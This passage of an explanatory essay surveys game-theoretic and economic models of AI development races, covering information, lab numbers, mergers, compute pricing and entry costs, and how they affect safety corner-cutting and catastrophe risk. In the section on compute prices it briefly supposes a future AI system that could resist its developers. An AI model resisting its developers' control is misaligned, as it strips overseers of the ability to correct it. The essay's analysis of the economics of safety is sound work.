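The race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', because a weak team then expects to win, and to suffer the consequences of its own shortcuts, as often as any other team. Once teams know their own strength, the weak ones become reckless, but a reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too. That is unlikely when capability is important, so with n teams the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ, where µ is the importance of capability. If teams also know their rivals' strength, two excellent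 teams will cut corners whenever they are closely matched. That is much more common, so the risk shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information, but knowing rivals' capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if each also knows the other's. The risk is lowest, at 50 percent, under complete ignorance, when neither team knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to complete ignorance, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

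### When luck also decides the winner

In the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, so a tiny lead is as good as a large one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for two states. A state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, at a rate that depends on m, a measure of how decisive the race is. If two equally capable states take full precautions and one then reduces its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 65 percent when m is 6, but only to 52.5 percent when m is 1. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

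States are less tempted to cut corners in a less decisive race, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues, so such races are usually safer. Luck also changes the effect of information. States that know nobody's capability, including their own, are still at least as safe as states that know only their own. But public knowledge of both capabilities is now riskier than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are nearly level drop precautions to get ahead. In a decisive race the second effect is larger. As luck becomes more important, states that know they are evenly matched restore their precautions quickly, while states that don't know their rival's capability respond more slowly.

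In the worked example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity (e) is 0.9, public knowledge becomes the riskier kind at an m of about 6. The reversal may not matter much for those values, because the earlier formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent with either kind of knowledge if the higher score always wins. The difference is much larger when e is 0.5 and µ is 4. Making capabilities public then raises the two-team risk from 4.7 to 12 percent.

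Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's precautions matter, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. Part of the benefit of a state's precautions then comes when its rival wins, and the state values its rival's success less than its own, so it takes fewer precautions. If the two states contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows any capabilities, their safety level falls by 45 percent, provided it was below the maximum to begin with. This version covers the possibility that Roussel and colleagues set aside, that the loser finishes a dangerous system anyway.

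The arms races of the 1950s illustrate the model. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. In the model, a state acts recklessly in this way when it thinks it is weak and can't see its rival's true strength. In space, by contrast, the United States learned from the launch of Sputnik that it had a close rival, and the government then gave its own delayed satellite programme higher priority. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because they were chosen as illustrations.

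Knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it has slowed down, so none of this is an argument against letting labs check for a slowdown. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance until they choose to stop, and endless racing can sustain itself if the firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped.

### Teams that copy success

In the model of Han and colleagues, teams choose their behaviour mainly by copying others rather than by calculating an equilibrium. Teams from a population, of 100 in most of the calculations, race in groups of n. Each team compares its average earnings with another team's, and the more the other has earned, the more likely the team is to copy its behaviour. Occasionally a team tries another behaviour at random. Han and colleagues calculate which behaviour prevails in the long run. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development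 in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* later adapted the game for human players.

The race is W steps long. A safe team completes one step per round and pays a cost c for its precautions. An unsafe team pays nothing and completes s steps per round, where s is greater than 1. The first team to finish wins a prize B, and teams that tie share it. During the race, the teams also divide a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. With probability p, an unsafe team suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. If it is caught cutting corners in any round, it also earns nothing from the market in that round.

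Leaving detection aside, the average payoffs per round in a race with k safe teams and n − k unsafe ones are:

Safe team: b/[k + s(n − k)] − c, plus B/(nW) if all n teams are safe

Unsafe team: (1 − p) × {sb/[k + s(n − k)] + sB/[W(n − k)]}.

The first term in each line is the team's share of the market, and the term with B is its share of the prize. Safe teams get part of the prize only if every team is safe.

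In the early regime, the finish is near and the prize outweighs everything else. In the main example, a prize of 10,000 over 100 steps is worth 100 per round, compared with a market (b) of 4 and a safety cost (c) of 1, so the terms with b and c hardly matter.

Each team earns B/(nW) if all are safe and (1 − p)sB/(nW) if all are unsafe. The teams are therefore better off with universal safety when p is greater than 1 − 1/s. At a speed advantage of s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.33 for any number of teams.

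Safety can be better for everyone without spreading. The authors' test is whether a single safe team is more likely to take over an unsafe population than a single unsafe team is to take over a safe one. In a large population, the answer depends on what each behaviour earns in total over all the possible mixes of teams. A safe team earns B/(nW) in the one mix where everyone is safe, and nothing in the rest. An unsafe team earns (1 − p)sB/W when it is the only one, half of that when there are two, a third when there are three, and so on. Write H_n for the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. Safety spreads when 1/n is greater than (1 − p) × s × H_n, which means that

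p > 1 − 1/(n·H_n·s).

At s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.78 for two teams, 0.88 for three and 0.94 for five, and it approaches 1 as the number of teams grows. One unsafe team is enough to deprive all the safe teams of the prize, and a race with more teams is more likely to include one.

The two levels divide races into three zones. In the innovation zone, where the setback risk is below 0.33, unsafe behaviour spreads and the teams earn more that way. In the dilemma zone, between 0.33 and the upper threshold, unsafe behaviour spreads even though the teams would all earn more if they were all safe. In the compliance zone, above the upper threshold, safe behaviour spreads without enforcement. A rule that enforces safety therefore raises the teams' earnings only in the dilemma zone. It is unnecessary in the compliance zone and lowers their earnings in the innovation zone.

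These zones correspond to the games in the earlier sections. If p is less than 1 − 1/(ns), a lone unsafe team earns more than it would by staying safe. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 0.33 and 1 − 1/(ns). When p is higher, the race is a coordination game, in which one unsafe team is enough to make the others prefer being unsafe.

| Teams (s = 1.5) | Safety is better for all above | A lone unsafe team gains below | Safety spreads above |
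|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| **3** | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| **5** | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Adding teams widens the range of risks that produce a prisoner's dilemma and raises the risk needed for safety to spread in a coordination game. For example, with two teams and a setback risk of 0.7, it is an equilibrium for both to choose safety, but teams that copy successful strategies will tend to move away from it. With three teams at the same risk, the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

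### How much the zones depend on the accounting

The lower boundary of 0.33 comes from counting earnings per round. Unsafe teams with s = 1.5 finish in two-thirds of the time, so the same prize is worth 50% more per round. Counting per round makes sense if teams run one race after another and can start the next one sooner. If they cared only about the total prize from a single race, they would gain nothing by all finishing early. Any setback risk would then make it better for all teams to be safe, and the early innovation zone would disappear. Counting the total prize seems more natural for a race to build the first AGI, which may happen only once. It is also harder to apply the idea that teams learn by copying the winners of earlier races to such a race.

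Social welfare here means the racers' average earnings, so it leaves out any damage to the public, as do the payoffs in the five-lab example.

In a variation, the safe teams in the race also lose some or all of their earnings after a setback. The early thresholds stay the same, because a safe team racing against an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost no earnings left to lose. The variation does not cover catastrophes in which a team loses more than it earned in the race, so it does not show that it never matters whether a disaster hits only the team that caused it.

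### When the finish is far away

If the race takes a million steps instead of 100, the same prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 per round, so what teams do depends on the market and the cost of safety. Detection now has a large effect. Suppose two teams share a market of 4, safety costs 1 and inspectors catch unsafe behaviour 60 percent of the time. The strategy of always being safe then spreads at any level of setback risk. But when that risk is below about 0.22, both teams would earn more if neither took precautions.

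The dilemma is the reverse of the early one, because teams take more care than is good for their joint earnings. Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers might need to encourage risk-taking in this zone. That conclusion again depends on counting only the teams' earnings, so it is a weak guide for technologies whose accidents harm other people.

Some teams in the model are conditionally safe, meaning they begin with precautions and abandon them once a rival has done so. In a short race, this doesn't change the thresholds, because the unsafe team's first-round lead is enough to win the prize. In a long race with little detection, conditional teams do better than teams that are always safe. Part of their advantage comes from a quirk in the payoffs, which assign them no setback risk even though they behave unsafely in nearly every round against an unsafe rival.

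In a long race, adding teams also makes safety less affordable. Without detection, universal safety is better for the teams only if p is greater than nc/b. In a market of 6 with a safety cost of 1, this threshold is 0.33 for two teams and 0.83 for five. With seven teams, each safe team would earn less from the market than it spent on precautions. This happens because the model keeps the market the same size as teams join, while each team pays the full cost of its own safety. The effect would be smaller if teams could share safety research.

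### When some teams matter more than others

Every team in this population is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead puts the teams in networks, where each team competes with its neighbours in two-team races and copies only them. In a square grid, where each team has four neighbours, almost nothing changes. In a scale-free network, where a few hubs have many links and most teams have few, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common in the early dilemma zone. It declines further if a team's neighbours also tend to be neighbours of each other.

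When the researchers divided each team's earnings by its number of links, the results went back to roughly those of the equal population, even though the links were still unequal. Hubs therefore seem to matter because they earn more in total, which makes their neighbours more likely to copy them.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then forced some teams to be safe in every race, starting with the best-connected. In short races where safety was collectively better, making the best-connected teams safe sharply reduced unsafe behaviour among the rest. In long races, it was usually enough to force only the single best-connected team, out of a thousand, to be safe. The whole population then became safe, even where taking risks would have earned the teams more.

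This suggests that regulators might achieve a lot by concentrating on a few influential developers. This reasoning fits the many companies that build AI products better than the frontier, where there may be only three or four labs, without many smaller rivals to influence. A frontier lab might also respond to a safe rival by overtaking it rather than copying it.

### What a fixed number of teams leaves out

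Like many race models, these two leave out entry and exit. This matters in the long race with seven safe teams, where each of the seven loses money. In an ordinary market some of them would leave, and the survivors might then be able to afford their precautions.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues also leaves out capital. Capability in it depends on luck, and two teams that merge become one competitor with no more capability than either could have had alone. Real labs gain much of their capability by buying chips and hiring researchers. A merged lab could pool these resources and widen its lead, which would give it more room for precautions if rivals' capabilities were public. A lab that was behind would also have another way to catch up besides cutting safety, if it could raise money. In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as Gan summarises it, dividing a fixed pool of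 industry resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

The teams can't bargain either. In the first model, they choose only once. In the second, the conditionally safe teams respond to their rivals but can't negotiate a limit or offer a rival something for keeping to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, as in the repeated RAND game, the threat of a future race can give two players a reason to hold back now. Neither of the older models shows whether that threat would work as well among five labs as among two.

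## Models in which one lab's catastrophe harms every lab

In one of the two older models, only the winner can cause a disaster, and in the other, a setback ruins only the team that took the risk. Economists writing in 2026 instead assumed that a catastrophe at one lab harms every lab, while only one lab can win the prize. They also varied the number of labs and the labs' resources.

### A private prize and a shared danger

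Gan models N identical labs during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each lab chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research, while safety research is fixed at 5 percent. A lab with a larger research share finishes sooner, but compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more compute when it reaches each stage and partly catches up. Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the finish from 18 months to only about 22.

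The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. It adds up over the months, and a cumulative hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75 percent. Each of the N labs contributes 1/N of the industry's hazard. If a catastrophe starts at any lab, all of them lose everything. Otherwise every lab ends up with a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize for commercial leadership.

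| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three labs |
|---|---|---|
| **N** | Number of labs | 3 |
| **r** | Discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by coming a month later | 0.25% |
| **B** | What each lab is worth if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins | 1 |
| **Π** | The winner's prize | 3 |
| **π** | The prize as a share of everything the labs could get, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |
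| **κ** | Contest sensitivity: each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ | 0.075 |
| **V** | Value of a month, the cumulative hazard removed if every lab takes one month longer | Depends on speed |

With κ at 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5, but doesn't guarantee that it wins.

### What a month's delay costs a lab

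Suppose three labs are level and one considers finishing a month later. It would receive its payoff a month later, a loss of r, or 0.25 percent. The delay would also lower its chance of winning, which is 1/N, by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N), here about 1.7 percentage points. Since the prize is worth 3, the lab would lose another 0.05, or 2.5 percent of its whole expected stake of B + Π/N = 2. In general, this second loss, as a share of the stake, is κ(N − 1)π/N.

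In return, the delay reduces the hazard. If every lab took a month longer, the industry's cumulative hazard would fall by V. One lab accounts for only 1/N of the hazard, so when it delays alone the fall is V/N, and its chance of surviving to collect its payoff rises by about that proportion. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

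Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle. With three labs, it is 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, all the labs take the extra month together, so no lab's odds change and the hazard falls by the full V. The only loss is from discounting, so the labs jointly gain from the delay whenever V ≥ r, where r is 0.25 percent a month.

Two forces account for the gap between the hurdles. The hazard externality adds (N − 1)r, because each lab counts only its own share of the harm its speed does to all labs. The contest for the prize adds κ(N − 1)π, because a head start takes chances of winning from rivals. With three labs, the externality adds 0.5 points and the contest adds 7.5.

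### Two, three and four labs

In the main case, V is larger when labs go faster. Labs slow down only until V falls to their hurdle, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

| | Two labs racing | Three labs racing | Four labs racing | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hurdle, per month** | 5.0% | 8.3% | 10.6% | 0.25% |
| **Compute for capability research** | 11% | 50% | 95% | 0.06% |
| **Length of takeoff, months** | 27.7 | 18 | 14.6 | 69 |
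| **Probability of catastrophe** | 53% | 75% | 81% | 6% |

The common rule amounts to a near-pause in capability research, and the labs would choose it for themselves if they could bind one another to it. Gan leaves out both the public's losses in a catastrophe and customers' benefits from faster progress.

If three labs can choose only between 50 percent research and 0.06 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff formula gives a lab these expected payoffs, in units of B:

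| Other labs speeding up | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **This lab restrains** | 1.59 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| **This lab speeds up** | 2.24 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

Speeding up is better in every column, but if all three labs do it, each gets 0.48 instead of 1.59, a loss of about 70 percent. Two labs choosing between 11 percent and 0.06 percent would face a milder prisoner's dilemma. If both sped up, each would lose about 45 percent of its payoff.

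Neither force alone produces much of a race. Without the contest, three labs would put only 0.33 percent of their compute into research, and the risk would be 12 percent. If each lab took into account all the danger its research creates but still competed for the prize, they would put in 3.1 percent and the risk would be 33 percent. The forces multiply each other, because a lab that bears only a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its odds of winning.

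No single figure measures how much of the danger comes from the contest, because the answer depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, while removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 percent.

### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75 percent for three labs are inputs from a policy proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which gives them "for the sake of example" and says they are highly uncertain. Gan also sets κ to make three labs choose to put half their compute into research, so the model can't be evidence that three real labs would race that fast.

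The 81 percent figure for four labs needs particular caution. Safety research takes 5 percent of compute, so a research share of 95 percent leaves none for customers. Labs in the model lose nothing by this, because they earn no revenue until the takeoff ends. Real labs depend on customers and investors, and would probably keep their research share well below 95 percent.

If the contest were half as sensitive to a head start, three racing labs would put 8 percent of compute into research and the risk would be 49 percent. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent risk to begin with, the hurdle for a racing lab would be 1.7 percent a month and a common rule would reduce the risk to about 4 percent. Racing remains far more dangerous than a common rule in both cases, and also when the full-speed takeoff lasts from 9 to 36 months.

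The relative importance of the two forces is less stable. When full-speed risk is 25 percent, the contest explains less than half of the gap, averaged over the two orders of removal. When the risk is below about 12 percent, the labs would put more than half of their compute into research even without a contest, because the danger would be too small to justify waiting. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, but these are for AI development in general, and a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous.

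### When each lab adds its own danger

Splitting a fixed industry hazard among the labs isolates the change in incentives, but it also implies that each lab becomes safer when another opens, which would be odd for real labs.

If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, equal to one-third of the hazard in the three-lab case, the hurdle in Gan's model becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π. The two assumptions give these hurdles, in percent a month:

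| Labs | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed industry hazard, split among the labs** | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| **Fixed hazard for each lab** | 7.5 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

In the second row, a lab faces the same hurdle in a field of five as in a field of two, so it goes at the same speed. Adding labs beyond the third makes each one slightly more careful. As the field grows, a lab's chance of winning the prize shrinks, and more of its stake is the business worth B that it will have whoever wins. It therefore has less reason to take risks to get ahead.

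With these inputs, total risk still rises with the number of labs, because five labs going at that speed create two and a half times as much hazard as two. The other results imply that the probability of catastrophe is roughly 56 percent with two labs and 87 percent with five.

The fall in the hurdle after the third lab also depends on B staying the same as more labs join. If the labs' businesses shared a market of fixed size, B would shrink as each lab joined, and the prize would matter as much as before. The hurdle would then rise with every extra lab, even if each one added its own danger.

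### When one lab holds back

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone. Gan fixes one lab's research share and lets its two rivals respond:

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab restrains | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50% (no restraint)** | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% |
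| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, a lab acting alone reduces risk by somewhat less than a third as much as a common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from eliminating the lab's own danger. If one lab slowed to 0.06 percent and its rivals stayed at 50 percent, risk would fall to about 61 percent, so the rivals' response accounts for only the last four points of the reduction.

When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down too or speed up. Their chances of winning improve, which has two opposite effects. Each rival has more to lose in a catastrophe, which favours caution. But it is also closer to an even chance of winning, where a month's lead changes the odds most, and this favours speed. If one of N equal labs slows down slightly, the first effect is stronger only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as large as B. This is always true with two labs. With three labs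 the prize must be more than 3 times B, and with five it must be more than 15 times. One lab's slowdown is therefore more likely to spread when there are few labs.

Rules that improve safety but don't limit speed, such as the audits in the White House accord of September 2026, also lose some of their effect. If every lab had to give 25 percent of its compute to safety research, racing labs would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research. Risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule limited speed as well. In a separate test, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut risk to 63 percent if the labs' speed didn't change. But the labs would go faster because each month of haste would seem less dangerous, so risk would fall only to 66 percent.

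### If every lab published its findings

In Gan's model, the race disappears if every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. The labs then share one frontier, so none can get ahead and speed no longer affects the prize.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. Without publication, a lab that speeds up receives its own payoff a full month earlier but adds only a third of the hazard that all three labs would add by speeding up together. When labs share findings, one lab's extra research brings everyone's arrival date forward by only a third of a month and still adds a third of the hazard. Each lab therefore faces the same trade-off between benefit and danger as the industry as a whole, and the hurdle falls to r, as it does under a common rule.

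This requires complete and immediate publication. If a lab can keep a finding to itself for three months, it has a three-month head start and part of the contest returns. Any research it keeps private has the same effect. The model leaves out the help that publication would give foreign rivals. It also covers the risk of misalignment but not the risk that someone uses published methods to do harm, so the result is not a general case for releasing powerful models.

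### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In Gan's model, each added lab brings its own compute, and the other labs keep theirs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead keep total resources fixed, so adding firms divides the same pool among more of them. The firms then put more of the pool into speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and less into safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

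A firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race, even though they expect achieving AGI to be worse for them than having no AGI at all. They do so "because other firms are racing," Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026). A firm that drops out still suffers any catastrophe its rivals cause, so it may as well try to win.

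Suppose, for example, that winning safely is worth 10 to a firm, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −20 whoever wins. If AGI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the winner can expect 8 − 4 = 4. If a more crowded race raises the risk to 40 percent, the winner can expect 6 − 8 = −2. But a firm can expect −8 if another firm wins, so it would still rather win. Tan's "suicide region" follows the same logic, except that Tan takes the level of danger as given, while here it depends on how many firms are racing.

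The critical number of firms matters for policy because the effect of resources on safety reverses there. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. In the real industry, the critical number would depend on how large the prize is, how bad a catastrophe would be and how well safety spending works, none of which anyone has measured.

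Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one firm. If a firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private firms. The commitment has to be credible from the beginning because, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, the firms in this model decide only once. They cannot later punish a firm that breaks its word.

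The model may also explain why a company would invest billions in AI while asking for regulation. A firm that expects to lose by racing, but would lose more by dropping out, has a selfish reason to want a rule that slows everyone.

### Cheaper and dearer compute

A government or a cloud provider could change what labs pay for compute instead of changing how much they have. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the labs' total performance. A disaster harms every lab, and in the main version of the model each lab separately risks causing one.

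The effect of the price depends on three numbers. Safety grows with the compute spent on it at a rate α, and performance grows with its compute at a rate β. The third number, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. For two identical labs, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely only if

θ > α/β.

For example, suppose α and β are both one-half, so that four times as much compute produces twice as much of either. A lab that quadruples both kinds of spending doubles its performance. It would also double its odds of avoiding a disaster, but the better performance divides those odds by 2^θ. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel. If θ is 2, the odds are halved, so a higher price for compute makes the labs safer because they use less of it. If θ is zero, the odds double, so a higher price makes the labs less safe.

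Nobody knows what θ will be for systems much more capable than today's. Jensen and colleagues mention experiments in which, as language models grew, their harmlessness and helpfulness increased at about the same rate. This gives some support to the idea that cheaper compute could help. But those experiments measured how models answered users' requests, and controlling a system that could resist its developers may be a different problem.

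A compute subsidy for one lab can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how large the subsidy is. A modest subsidy often intensifies the race. A very large one leaves the other lab unable to compete, so the favoured lab can spend its cheap compute on safety without fear of losing. In the model, a large enough subsidy brings the probability of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. This result depends on the prize having a fixed size. If a more capable system were worth more even to a lab without serious rivals, the favoured lab would spend some of the subsidy on performance.

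Subsidising the less careful lab can be safer than subsidising the more careful one. Suppose one lab is more careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does. Subsidising the careful lab puts pressure on its rival, which then cuts corners by more than the careful lab can make up for. Subsidising the rival relieves that pressure, and the careful lab is less inclined to respond recklessly. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the less careful lab was safer for many of the parameter values they tried. They found a clear case for subsidising the careful lab when its rival thought safety was trivially easy and only the winner could cause a disaster.

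They reached these conclusions by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, mostly with two labs, so they call the conclusions robust observations rather than mathematical results.

### When mergers and compute limits lower risk

The case for mergers is strongest when the danger is shared and a head start is valuable. In Gan's main case, going from three racing labs to two cuts the risk from 75 to 53 percent. The best common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months would cut the risk to 47 percent. Having fewer labs also lowers total risk when each lab adds its own danger, at least for the inputs Gan tried.

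However, this comparison is more like closing a lab than merging two, because the remaining labs have no more compute than before. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a comparison closer to a merger, keeping the industry's resources constant, and also find that consolidation reduces danger. Both comparisons concern the number of labs, but a real merger also changes their relative strength. If two laggards merged and caught up with the leader, the result could be the kind of even race that Roussel and colleagues found most tempting. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a race also leads to more corner-cutting when capabilities are public. A merger that gave the leader a much larger advantage would be more likely to reduce risk in those models.

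Merging all the labs into one would end the contest and make the surviving lab bear all the harm that the labs had been doing to one another, but not the harm to the public. According to Choi and colleagues, a monopolist would deploy an AI system at the right time for society only if the ratio of the harm it ignores to the harm it must pay for equaled the ratio of consumers' benefit to its own profit. Suppose a firm would be liable for a tenth of the damage from an accident and consumers gained as much as it did. The harm it ignored would be nine times its liability, while the benefit it ignored would only equal its profit, so it would deploy too readily even without a rival.

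Choi and colleagues also show that two firms can be more cautious than would maximize their joint profits. If their systems are similar and testing before release is unreliable, each may wait for the other to deploy first and reveal whether the technology is safe. A merger could then speed up deployment. The model assumes that firms can discover dangers and reverse them by withdrawing a product, so this result would not apply to a catastrophe that nobody could undo.

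Whether a limit on compute reduces risk depends on what labs give up when they have less of it. If they mainly give up speed, or if performance makes safety much harder, a limit reduces risk. If there are few labs and they would have spent the compute on safety, a limit could delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda, in UChicago News, therefore suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

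A regulator could avoid some of this uncertainty by limiting what labs do with their compute instead of how much they have. One proposal from the AI Futures Project would reserve at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that labs must publish, leaving 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, limiting capability research to 5 percent at all three labs would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, even if safety research stayed at its usual 5 percent. Such a rule doesn't rely on labs choosing to spend their resources on safety, but auditors would have to determine what each lab was using its chips for.

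## How entry costs limit the number of labs

Gan, like Armstrong and colleagues, fixes the number of labs in advance, but real firms choose whether to enter, and many decide they can't afford to. Economists developed most of the theory of entry in the late 1970s and the 1980s, for ordinary industries. It explains how a race that many firms would like to join can end up with two or three labs. It also suggests that some of the forces that keep rivals out make the remaining labs race harder.

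### The entry condition

A lab joins a race only if its expected profit from racing is at least its entry cost. That profit depends on how many other labs join. Suppose n equal labs compete for a prize V by spending money, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. A lab that spends 20 out of a total of 100 has a 20 percent chance.

Each lab raises its spending until another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings. In equilibrium, each spends V(n − 1)/n² and wins with probability 1/n, so its expected profit is

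V/n − V(n − 1)/n² = V/n².

If the entry cost is F, labs keep joining as long as V/n² is at least F. The number that enter is therefore √(V/F), rounded down. These illustrative numbers assume a prize of 100:

| Entry cost | Labs that enter | Racing spending per lab | Racing spending by all labs | Profit per lab after the entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 | 9 | 90 | 0 |
| **10** | 3 | 22 | 67 | 1 |
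| **25** | 2 | 25 | 50 | 0 |

If the entry cost is between 25 and 100, only one lab enters. Because it has no rivals to outspend, it spends almost nothing beyond the entry cost to win the prize.

Each lab's profit falls with the square of the number of labs because the labs divide the prize and also spend part of its value competing for it. When the number of labs falls from ten to two, each lab spends almost three times as much on racing, but their total spending falls by nearly half. The smaller field is therefore more dangerous if the danger depends on the winner's effort, but safer if it depends on the combined effort of all the labs. Racing models differ on the effect of numbers partly because they are built on different assumptions about which effort matters.

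The number of labs depends only on the ratio of the prize to the entry cost. Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that rising training costs quickly reduce the number of labs a market of a given size can support, but that the expected market is also growing, and it is unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster. If the entry cost tripled every year while the prize doubled, a field of ten labs would shrink to three in five years, whereas all ten could stay if both tripled.

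Risk can make entry much more costly for a new lab than the bill for chips and researchers. Pindyck, an economist at MIT, calculates a "full" sunk cost of entry that includes the risk a new firm takes on, and finds that under reasonable assumptions it far exceeds the direct cost. If a direct cost of 10 deterred firms as much as a cost of 25 with no risk, two labs would enter instead of three.

### Old labs and new ones

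A newcomer must expect to recover everything it is about to spend, while an established lab can ignore what it has already spent. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates this advantage for companies that run models. It measures cost per petabyte of data that chips move through their memory, since this movement limits how fast they can produce text. A company that buys new chips in 2026 faces a full cost of about 17 cents per petabyte. An incumbent can keep running older, written-off chips for about 5 cents, so it could still make money at a price too low for the newcomer to recover its investment.

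Frontier labs get only part of this advantage, because they have to keep paying to train new models to stay in the race. According to Korinek and Vipra, all four top-ranked labs in November 2024 had released or updated their best model within the previous three months. A lab that has paid for one generation of models must still decide whether the next is worth its cost, so the number of frontier labs can fall even if no lab is trying to drive out the others.

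Sheldon (2008) describes the same process in *The Biotechnology Sector*, a paper on genetically modified crops. If an industry has more firms than it can support, some merge, and others leave when their facilities become obsolete rather than pay to replace them.

### Price competition after entry

Sheldon derives the same square-root rule for markets in which firms sell identical products and choose how much to produce, with the size of the market in place of the prize. A market four times as large then supports twice as many firms.

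If the firms compete on price instead, two sellers of identical products undercut each other until the price just covers the cost of serving a customer. Neither recovers its entry cost, so a second firm that foresees this stays out, however small that cost is. This is why at most one AI provider enters in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*. An industry may therefore have a single seller because potential entrants expected intense price competition. Product differences soften that competition and leave room for more firms.

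The leading AI labs don't fit this prediction neatly. Korinek and Vipra thought that price competition among them in 2024 was close to the ruthless kind, with prices barely covering the cost of running the models, yet several labs had entered. They compare the labs to digital platforms in the early 2000s, when many firms accepted years of losses because each hoped to be among the few survivors. On this view, the prize in the entry condition is the profit labs expect after a shake-out, so current losses don't show that entry was a mistake.

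### When labs can outspend one another

So far we have treated the entry cost as fixed, like the price of the smallest efficient factory. But frontier labs largely choose how much to spend on quality, and each lab's choice affects what its rivals must spend to keep up. The economist John Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost. Advertising and research are the usual examples. When a market grows, winning customers from rivals becomes more valuable, so firms spend more to win them, and a newcomer must match that spending.

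A small change to the contest shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a lab that doubles its spending multiplies its odds against each rival by about 2.6 instead of 2. Formally, each lab's chance of winning is now in proportion to its spending raised to the power 1.4. In equilibrium, each lab spends 1.4 × V(n − 1)/n² and expects a profit, before its entry cost, of

V × [n − 1.4(n − 1)]/n².

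With three labs, the expression in brackets is 0.2. With four it is −0.2, so four labs could not all compete on equal terms without losing money, whatever the size of the prize. With an entry cost of 1, the two contests compare as follows:

| Prize | Labs, if doubling spending doubles the odds | Labs, if it multiplies the odds by 2.6 | Spending per lab in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 10 | 3 | 31 |
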